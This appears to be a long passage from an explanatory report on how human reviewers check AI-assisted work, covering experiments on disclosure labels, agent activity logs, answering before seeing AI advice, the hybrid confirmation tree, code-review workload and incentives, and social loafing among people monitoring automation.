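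Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. One group was told that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that a human team member called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. The 813 usable responses showed no significant differences between the groups overall.

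An effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts (23 per cent of those surveyed). Among them, those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work found about 16 per cent fewer errors than those who thought they were checking a tool's output, and were more likely to ask for someone else to review the work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which dates the public version of the paper to July 2026, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People blame themselves for mistakes they make in an ordinary spreadsheet, but if it has a name, they might come to believe that Steve got it wrong.

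That may be right, but the subgroup is small. If its share was the same among the 813 respondents, it had about 190 people, or about 60 per label. According to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard and colleagues, 2026), the researchers balanced the groups by field, how often the managers reviewed others' work and their use of AI, but not by whether their employer had put AI on its organisation chart. When an experiment finds no average effect but does find one in a subgroup, the usual advice is to repeat the experiment before believing the subgroup result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which announces the team's article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports 18 per cent fewer errors from a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup.

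The teachers and managers in these experiments were told that the work came from either a person or a machine. None were told that a named colleague had done the work with an AI tool, which is the label a three-party workflow needs. An attending who hears that the resident used AI has to consider both the resident and the tool, and might assume that the resident has already caught the tool's errors.

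### When disclosure helps

Disclosure helped the mammogram readers described in the last section, hurt the teachers when the mark was harsh, and made no difference on average to the managers. Studies of people outside professional review are just as mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of the participants who were warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others. But The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which labelling science posts on social media as AI-generated made false posts more credible and true ones less so.

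Differences in what reviewers knew about the AI beforehand explain much of this disagreement. A label changes which errors a reviewer expects, and it helps when those expectations are accurate. The mammogram readers had a page describing the system's accuracy and common failures, while the teachers saw only the words "AI system" and had to rely on their existing beliefs about machines. Megalokonomou, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, suggests that the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. The strict and generous AIs were both wrong in this experiment, but a teacher with that belief will correct only the generous one.

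The teachers' answers support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, yet teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. They also answered these questions after marking, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

A general warning may do little more than make people think about errors. Warned participants were more likely to say they had noticed errors, but their estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly from those of unwarned participants (an average of 24.4 per cent for the warned group, against 20.5 for the unwarned).

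It also matters whether the reviewer learns where to look. Suppose a junior's report makes 40 factual statements, five of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to verify ten. Choosing at random, the reviewer finds 1.25 errors on average, and a note that the report is "AI-assisted" does nothing to improve the choice. If the junior marks ten statements as taken from the AI and unchecked, and four of the five errors are among them, a reviewer who verifies those ten finds four. (A junior willing to mark ten unchecked statements could of course check them first, but some will lack the knowledge to do it.)

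*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes building such marks into the software. The software would label each passage of a draft by its source (the scanner's settings, a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or a finding confirmed by a radiologist) and flag unsupported claims. The design has not been tested. It could backfire in a teaching hospital, because a resident who over-relies on the tool would confirm its wrong finding, and the attending would then see the error marked as checked by a doctor.

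Marks of this kind can't show what is missing. Draft One's drafts had no sentence about the sweating suspect to mark, and the fracture tool's blank result contains no passage. For omissions, the reviewer needs a different kind of disclosure, such as a note that Draft One works only from sound.

### Why juniors may keep quiet

All of this assumes that the junior tells the truth, and juniors have a reason not to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorize images. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answers. A human resources specialist would help to decide which of them were invited back at double the pay. Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate they were, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to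 the AI's answer.

Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when their reliance was private and in 26.2 per cent when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 per cent when it was private to 76.4 per cent when it was visible. With their reliance visible, they thought about their first answers for two seconds longer, but those answers were no better. They also became no more selective about which recommendations they followed, and just followed the AI less, including when it was right. This is discouraging for a supervisor who hopes that visibility will make juniors more careful.

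The freelancers worried more about seeming unsure of themselves than about seeming lazy or unskilled. After the task, Almog let them choose one quality to emphasise in the public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled.

The freelancers had good reason to worry. Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another, with pay that depended only on their eventual partner's accuracy. The raters still marked people down for using AI, treating three extra accepted recommendations as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew of their strong records did not bring their use of AI back up.

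Almog measured reduced use, not concealment, because the software recorded every switch and the freelancers could not hide it. For a resident who writes the disclosure by hand, using the tool and leaving it out of the disclosure is easier than using it less. Some juniors probably do this, since Almog cites a university survey by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their use of AI. Reviewers would then see AI labels mainly on the work of candid juniors. If they checked that work harder, they would give less attention to the unlabelled AI work.

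An automatic log would solve the problem of honesty, but Almog's results suggest that it would also lead some juniors to reject good advice. When the tool is usually right, as in this experiment, showing reviewers how juniors used it lowers accuracy. Many laboratory studies instead use deliberately faulty advice, and there a reluctance to follow it would have prevented errors.

### Showing the reviewer each step

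An organisation could go further and give the reviewer the whole record of what the AI did. AI agents that browse the web or write code already produce such records, which list the planned steps, describe each action and often include screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on whether these records help users find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

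In the first study, employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once with the standard display. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site also ended with a wrong answer, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the section that listed them. Participants found the record long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

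The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Written reasons had a similar effect in the tutoring experiment.

For the third study, the researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly improved (0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. The added confidence is the more worrying result for a workplace,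 because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague or reopen the file.

These people were checking an agent's work for themselves, but a senior reviewing a junior's work would have to read the agent's record as well as the junior's report, and reading both could take longer than doing the task. A short list of assumptions is more practical. For the hiring-test notebooks, the list could have included one line on where the "left" label came from. That line would have been hard to find among the hundreds of others in the full record.

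## The order in which junior, AI and reviewer judge

In the usual order, the AI has already influenced the junior's answer by the time the reviewer sees it. An attending who reads a resident's draft before studying the image can therefore adopt the AI's mistake without seeing the AI's output. Changing the order can let the junior form a view before seeing the AI's answer, or let the reviewer form one before seeing either answer.

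### Four ways to read one X-ray

In most workplaces the AI judges first, then the junior, then the reviewer, as with the wrist fracture that the tool left unmarked. If the resident accepts the tool's reading and the attending anchors on the resident's draft, both doctors repeat the software's error, and the patient's record looks as if three separate readings agreed.

The resident could instead read the image first, write "possible fracture near the joint", and only then open the tool's result and see the blank. The resident may still drop the idea, but the attending can see that they changed their mind, and about which line, only if the software saves the first answer and passes it on.

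With blind review, the attending reads the image before seeing either the draft or the tool's result. This requires a full second reading. When the two doctors disagree, the attending usually has to choose between their answers, and by then has seen both and is no longer blind.

The last option, calling the attending only when the resident and the tool disagree, misses every case of over-reliance if the resident has already seen the tool's answer. If the resident commits to a reading before seeing that answer, "possible fracture" conflicts with the tool's blank result and the case goes to the attending.

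### Does answering first protect the junior?

Some evidence supports the common advice to form an answer before looking at the AI's. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people who answered first followed fewer wrong recommendations. People who saw the recommendation first worked faster and felt more confident. But radiologists who answered first also made less use of AI advice that was more accurate than they were, and one experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

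Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found a similar trade-off among master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles in small groups. The researchers scripted the supposed AI's answers, with 13 right and six wrong. Every student first answered alone. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw it first. The groups that discussed first were misled less often by wrong advice but rejected right advice more often. Their final answers were 75 per cent correct, against 79 per cent for the other groups.

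That gap is less than one puzzle in 19, and with so few groups it could easily be chance. The groups that talked first had also started from a lower score, and they had one minute to consider the AI's answer while the others had two. The more believable finding is that answering first seems to make people hold on to their answers, whether right or wrong. For a junior whose unaided answers are worse than the AI's, answering first could easily do more harm than good.

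Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not always protect correct answers. In the Milan mammogram experiment, radiologists gave up correct readings they had already made about as often as they followed wrong advice that they saw first.

### AI help from the start or as a later check

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared the two orders in a real clinical task. Eight professional sleep scorers, each with at least four years' experience, marked arousals, which are brief sleep disturbances visible in recordings of brain activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

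Each scorer marked about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, they had the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they marked the whole recording alone, then went through it again with the suggestions and could add or delete marks. In one recording of each pair, the AI also showed its confidence and the signals behind each suggestion.

Scorers tended to count too few arousals, and using AI to check their work afterwards reduced the undercount by about 24 percentage points compared with having AI from the start. Kraft and colleagues found that the timing made no significant difference to whether scorers marked the right individual events. Checking afterwards took about twice as long, with a median of 38 minutes instead of 18 when the AI gave no explanations, and 66 instead of 36 when it did. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the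 start.

The better totals depend on which annotations are treated as correct. Kraft and colleagues measured them against the annotations used to train the AI, which a single expert had made for each patient. For the two recordings that the scorers had first marked without help, the researchers also built a consensus from those marks and the original expert's. The table shows the average scorer's results on these two recordings. The F1 score combines the share of true events that a scorer found with the share of the scorer's marks that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

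| | Alone | After the AI check |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that matched the consensus | 51 | 64 |
| Marks that did not | 56 | 90 |
| F1 score against the consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| F1 score against the AI's training annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The check added 13 correct marks and 34 false ones, measured against the consensus. The AI had led the scorers to mark like the expert it was trained on, which is an improvement only if that expert was right.

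The scorers had formed their own answers first, but they still adopted many of the AI's false alarms. They rarely deleted their own marks. Half of them deleted none when the AI gave explanations, and only one scorer deleted any when it didn't. Committing to an answer first may do more to stop people from deleting marks than from adding them, because adding a mark at a spot they had passed over doesn't feel like changing their mind.

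The scorers agreed barely more than they would have by chance, so the consensus is an unreliable standard. It also favours unaided work, because it came largely from the scorers' own unaided marks. Each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, so some of the apparent effect of timing may come from differences between patients.

In the start-first condition, one scorer finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the AI's suggestions and skipping everything in between. Another said AI help from the start was "somewhat tempting for newcomers". No newcomers took part, so the study cannot show how tempting they would find it.

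### Showing the reviewer two opinions

If the junior answers without the AI, a reviewer can compare two separate opinions. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) was an early test of whether a second opinion helps the person who makes the final decision. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review without AI.

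In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews these changes amount to 0.6 fewer errors where the AI was wrong and 0.9 more where it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

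The participants seem to have used disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI, without working out who was right. They followed the AI less whenever the other worker disagreed with it, even when the AI was correct. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, those outside the control group could ask for a second opinion. Only about a third of them did. Among the 31 who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for similar people without that option. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is the most hopeful result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask. They were also poor at choosing when to ask, doing so on 51 per cent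 of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right.

The participants were not reading carefully. The 20 reviews totaled at least 5,600 words, yet half of the participants in the first experiment finished in under three minutes. The results therefore describe people looking for a shortcut. A hurried attending may behave the same way, but one who rechecks the image when the resident and the tool disagree should do better.

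### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues, whose simulations supplied some of the earlier figures on shared errors, tested a formal version of calling the reviewer only on disagreement. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it has four steps:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
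4. If they differ, a second person judges the case, and the second person's answer is final.

In the simulations, the second person had seen neither of the earlier answers. Every question had two possible answers, so the second person always sided with either the first person or the AI, and the result matched a majority vote among the three. With a dozen possible diagnoses, the second person could give a third answer, which the rule does not cover. A hospital would also have to decide what counts as agreement between two written reports.

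#### What the datasets showed

The researchers simulated these steps using the ten existing datasets, not a live trial. The datasets held about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. Besides skin cancer and hotel reviews, the tasks included classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared this with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice and made the final choice themselves.

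The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data. Four datasets also had a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The last three all came from a task on fake hotel reviews, where people without AI were right 51 per cent of the time, so a tie-breaker would do little better than chance.

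The tree's advantage came from cases where the AI was right, which made up 77 per cent of the total. In those cases, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than they were. If those two gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its overall advantage only if the AI were wrong nearly half the time. An organisation that wants better decisions overall could reasonably choose the tree, but one that is mainly worried about AI mistakes has reason to hesitate.

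#### Why people make poor use of advice

To explain the result, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which describes how well people can tell a real signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The model covers only cases where the AI contradicts the person's first answer. Its two inputs are how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, on average 34 per cent of the time, and when it was wrong, on average 20 per cent.

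The gap between these rates measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and their general level measures how willing they are to take advice at all. The model converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, which gives

discrimination = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

bias = −½ × [z(0.34) + z(0.20)] ≈ 0.63

A discrimination score of zero would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so 0.43 is poor. A positive bias means that they leaned towards rejecting advice.

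The tree avoids the problem because nobody has to judge the advice. The tie-breaker only has to solve the case. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, and that they make their errors independently. These accuracies are invented but close to the averages in the data. Out of 1,000 cases, the numbers decided correctly would be:

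| First person and AI | Cases | AI as adviser | Tree, tie-breaker right 70% of the time | Tree, measured tie-breaker rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 140 | 112 | 98 | 66 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 240 | 82 | 168 | 170 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 754 | 826 | 796 |

The last column uses the tie-breakers' rates from the simulations, 47 per cent when the AI was wrong and 71 per cent when it was right. Its advantage over AI as adviser is 42 cases per 1,000, close to the pooled result. The advantage would have been 72 if tie-breakers had been equally good on every case. It is 30 cases smaller because people tend to make errors on the same cases as the AI.

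This is also the best evidence here on blind review. The tie-breakers had seen no earlier answer, yet they gave the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time. Hiding earlier answers prevents a reviewer from copying a mistake, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake independently. People who had answered correctly and then saw wrong AI advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, well above the tie-breakers' 47 per cent. This doesn't show that seeing AI advice makes anyone better at rejecting it, because those people had already solved the case, while the tie-breakers had to start from scratch.

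In the invented example, accepting every AI answer unchecked would give 800 correct decisions, about as many as the tree. Berger and colleagues similarly found in the model that when the AI is much more accurate than the people, taking more of its advice can match or beat the tree, because a weak tie-breaker limits the tree's accuracy.

#### The errors nobody reviews

The bottom rows of the table contain the cases that the tree can never correct. If the resident and the tool both overlook the crack, their answers match and the case closes. In the ten datasets, the AI was wrong in about 23 per cent of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in 13 per cent. In roughly 10 per cent of all cases, then, the person and the AI made the same mistake, and no tie-breaker would have reviewed the case. An attending who reviewed every draft would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

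Berger and colleagues compared the tree with one person advised by an AI, not with that kind of review, so part of the tree's gain may come simply from adding a second person. A rough calculation suggests that full review could do better than the tree. The mammogram readers in the double-reading experiment corrected 48 per cent of errors and made about 5 per cent of correct readings wrong. A reviewer with the same rates would raise the 754 correct decisions in the table to about 833, compared with the tree's 796. The rates come from a different task, so the exact figure means little. The reviewer would also have to read all 1,000 cases, whereas the tree's tie-breaker would read 380.

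In the real datasets, the tie-breaker's share ranged from 22 per cent of book reviews to 49 per cent of hotel reviews. This takes less expert time than reviewing everything, but it adds work for a department that now lets one person decide with AI advice.

Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, and their figures support this. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, the researchers sorted them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. People in the bottom third did 17 points better in a tree with a top-third tie-breaker than with AI advice alone, and people in the top third did 5.6 points better. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, all three groups did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice. However, the groups were based on measured accuracy, and senior staff are not necessarily more accurate.

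A senior who receives only disputed cases might also behave differently from the people in the data, who judged an ordinary mix of cases and did not know that anyone had disagreed. Knowing about the disagreement could make the senior more careful, but it could also mislead them if they learn that the AI is usually right in these disputes and start guessing in its favour.

#### Choosing which errors to risk

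*The hybrid confirmation tree*, the companion paper, compares the method with a majority vote among three people. In six datasets, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. The advantage shrinks as the AI's answers become more like the people's. If the answers are nearly identical, disagreements are rare and the tree can't outperform both the AI and the human vote.

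The companion paper also points out that an organisation can adjust the machine more easily than the people. Doctors will miss more fractures if two of them must see a fracture before anyone treats it, and raise more false alarms if one opinion is enough. In the tree, the hospital could set the fracture tool to mark fainter lines. A resident who overlooked the crack would then be more likely to disagree with the tool, which would send the X-ray to the attending. The attending would also see many more harmless shadows, because each extra false mark that the resident rejects is another disagreement to settle.

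## Workload, incentives and shared responsibility

Each false mark that a resident rejects takes a few minutes of the attending's time, leaving less for other cases. In most experiments so far, reviewers had time for each case and their main task was finding errors. At work, a competent reviewer may have too little time and little reason to look closely at drafts that are nearly always right and that a colleague has supposedly already checked.

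### More work for the same reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 of the company's developers, found that the company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

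The number of active developers grew too, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
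| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't show how many had stopped reading the changes. But if the shares and the total volume start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

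All changes received less review, and reviewers did not appear to single out AI-written ones, which drew slightly more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author. The extra work came from senior developers, who were best placed to review, as well as from juniors. Adopting AI raised output by 27 per cent among developers below senior level and by 42 per cent among seniors, though the difference was not significant.

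The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier one, did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but many faults never lead to a revert, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. The leak in the hiring-test notebooks would probably never have led to one, because the program ran and its accuracy looked excellent. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the share of reverts, since new changes count immediately while their faults may take months to surface.

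Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline would be hard to detect. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught problems that humans no longer caught, or human comments had never prevented many reverts.

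Overall waiting times recovered because more changes skipped careful review, not because the company got faster at it. Among merged changes that a human had commented on, one in ten took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Near the end of the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

Code review has become sparser elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Compared with all changes in early 2024, AI-assisted changes by June 2026 received 36 per cent as many review comments per thousand lines, and other changes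 received 46 per cent as many. Wordier code would lower these comment rates even if reviewers worked just as hard, and some of the other changes were probably unlabelled AI work. Still, a large volume of AI-written changes may well draw reviewers' attention away from work done without AI.

Contributors who know the code least may get the least scrutiny. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot* (2026) studied, 67.5 per cent of AI-assisted pull requests came from people with no ownership of the code, and most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted pull requests from low-ownership contributors faster than those from core members, whereas without AI such contributors had waited longer. Low-ownership contributors may have picked easier tasks, so the faster approvals don't prove that reviewers were careless.

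Busy reviewers also look for substitutes for reading the work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, experienced developers described settling for efficient oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Passing tests does not guarantee correctness, because tests cover only what someone thought to check.

### When checking does not pay

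Even a reviewer with a free afternoon has to decide whether to spend it checking. If the reviewer weighs only personal costs and benefits, a check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance of finding it × reviewer's stake > cost of checking

A reviewer's stake is how much better off they are for catching an error than for missing it. It can include pay, reputation, legal liability and the wish not to harm a patient. Suppose a check costs the reviewer 20, in money or equivalent effort, and finds 80 per cent of errors. If 10 per cent of the work is wrong, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the stake exceeds 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 250. If 1 per cent is wrong, the stake must exceed 2,500.

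The organisation usually has more to lose from a missed error than the reviewer does. For example, if a missed error costs a hospital 10,000 and the attending 1,000, a check benefits the hospital when more than 0.25 per cent of drafts are wrong, but benefits the attending only when more than 2.5 per cent are. Between those rates, the attending has no personal incentive to make checks that would benefit the hospital.

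A slightly better AI tool can therefore make patients less safe. When 2.6 per cent of drafts are wrong, this attending checks them, and about 0.5 per cent of reports go out wrong. At 2.4 per cent, the attending stops checking, and all 2.4 per cent go out wrong. The tool's error rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent before patients were as safe as before. Real attention presumably fades gradually instead of stopping at a threshold, but the direction is the same. More careful juniors can have the same effect, because the reviewer responds to the error rate in the work they submit.

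Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in a 2025 paper, "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that when vigilance becomes more expensive, a firm may rationally delay adopting a better tool, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

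*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved a more general version. In its model, finished work is wrong only if the AI makes an error, with probability *p*, and the worker fails to notice it. If pay rises in proportion to the worker's accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Other schemes based on accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons with other workers, might slow that growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

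On the figures above, when 1 per cent of the work is wrong, checking an item raises the chance that it is correct by only 0.8 percentage points. To make that check worth 20 to the reviewer, the firm must pay 2,500 for every correct item, and nearly all of that money goes on items that were already correct.

The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero and depends only on whether the finished work is right, but neither is quite true of professional work. A doctor who misses a fracture may face a lawsuit, which gives the doctor a reason to be careful without the hospital paying a bonus. A hospital that keeps the resident's draft could also pay the attending 2,500 for each genuine correction, which would average only 20 per item. But someone would have to confirm every correction, or the hospital would be paying attendings to overturn correct work.

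Conscience might also keep the stake high enough, but that can't be calculated. Experiments suggest that people do slacken. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with a better or a worse AI. Those with the better one spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert and critical. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. That may be sensible if confident predictions are nearly always right. In both experiments people used the AI's advice directly, so neither shows how much a reviewer slackens when a colleague's drafts improve.

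### Counting on each other

A resident and an attending each have less reason to check the tool's result when they believe the other has checked it or will. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone.

If the junior and the reviewer rely on each other to catch errors, review could lose most of its benefit. In the invented department, 39 of the AI's 100 errors got past both of them. Suppose this reliance raises the number of errors the junior accepts from 60 to 75, and the share of those that the reviewer misses from 65 to 75 per cent. Then 56 errors get past both, only slightly fewer than the 60 that would get through if the original junior had no reviewer.

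Aviation researchers have tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The experiment was later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended a response. In each session it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped to monitor and did multiplication problems.

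Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, an average of only about 0.6 of the six events would have been missed by both. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

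This doesn't prove that the pairs loafed, because the co-pilots had sums to do and both members could have believed the same wrong message. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, noted that the crew experiment had not measured how much each person checked. In 2016 they measured this with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking on two readings. Some had sole responsibility, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

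People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people working independently, each checking as much as the solo group, would have covered about 137. A larger sample might have shown a real advantage for pairs, but they still missed much of the expected gain. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many errors they caught.

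Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments comparing people who monitored automation alone with people who had a partner. People who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as those working alone, and the pair together did better than one person.

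These partners monitored the same system side by side, whereas a reviewer checks the work after the junior. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came closer to that sequence by using a robot as the first inspector. According to an article by Reynolds for the British Psychological Society, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected. Of the five defects that the researchers compared, those working alone missed 16 per cent on average and those following the robot missed 34 per cent.

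Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people following the robot looked at the same places with less attention. If so, a department can't detect this problem by recording how long its reviewers spend on a case or whether they open every image.

The students knew that researchers were watching them and never worked directly with the robot. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. A senior who signs the final report carries more responsibility than a student in an equal pair, so the loss may be smaller. But the managers who more often wanted someone else to review an "AI team member's" work may have been passing responsibility along. No published experiment seems to have measured loafing between a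 junior who uses AI and the senior who reviews the result.

### Matching review to risk

When work doubles but reviewers' hours don't, an organisation can limit the work or review some of it less. It could, for example, make juniors wait for one piece to clear review before submitting another. This protects the reviewer's time but sacrifices some of the output that justified buying the tool, and none of these studies tested it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without a human.

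A rule for choosing which items to check works best if it picks those most likely to contain errors. Suppose that 1,000 items contain ten errors, and that a risk rule picks out 200 items containing eight of them. Four per cent of the selected items are wrong, so the stake needed to justify a check falls from 2,500 to 625. Checking these items costs 4,000 and catches 6.4 errors on average. Checking all 1,000 would cost 20,000 and catch eight, if reviewers stayed attentive through 990 correct items.

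Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment let the AI decide cases when it was confident and sent the rest to people. Under this policy, nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, just as nobody reviews mistakes shared by the person and the AI in the hybrid confirmation tree. A safer rule would also use facts that don't come from the AI, such as the type of injury, the junior's experience and how much harm a mistake would do.

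Making checks easier helps with any pile of work. If software takes the reviewer straight to the evidence and halves the effort of a check, the stake needed to motivate that check also halves. Cachon makes a similar point in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, and also argues that knowing which tasks an AI handles reliably is a separate skill.

### Random deep checks and planted errors

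Under risk-weighted review, someone still needs to check the items that the rule left out. In a random deep check, an expert redoes a few approved items from scratch, which can expose errors that everyone else missed. But finding rare errors this way takes a large sample. The 800 low-risk items in the example contain two errors, and a random sample of 100 has less than a one-in-four chance of including at least one of them. Random checks also give reviewers only a weak incentive. If the department redoes one item in ten, it discovers only a tenth of a reviewer's misses, so the penalty for each discovered miss must be ten times as large to create the same incentive as redoing every item.

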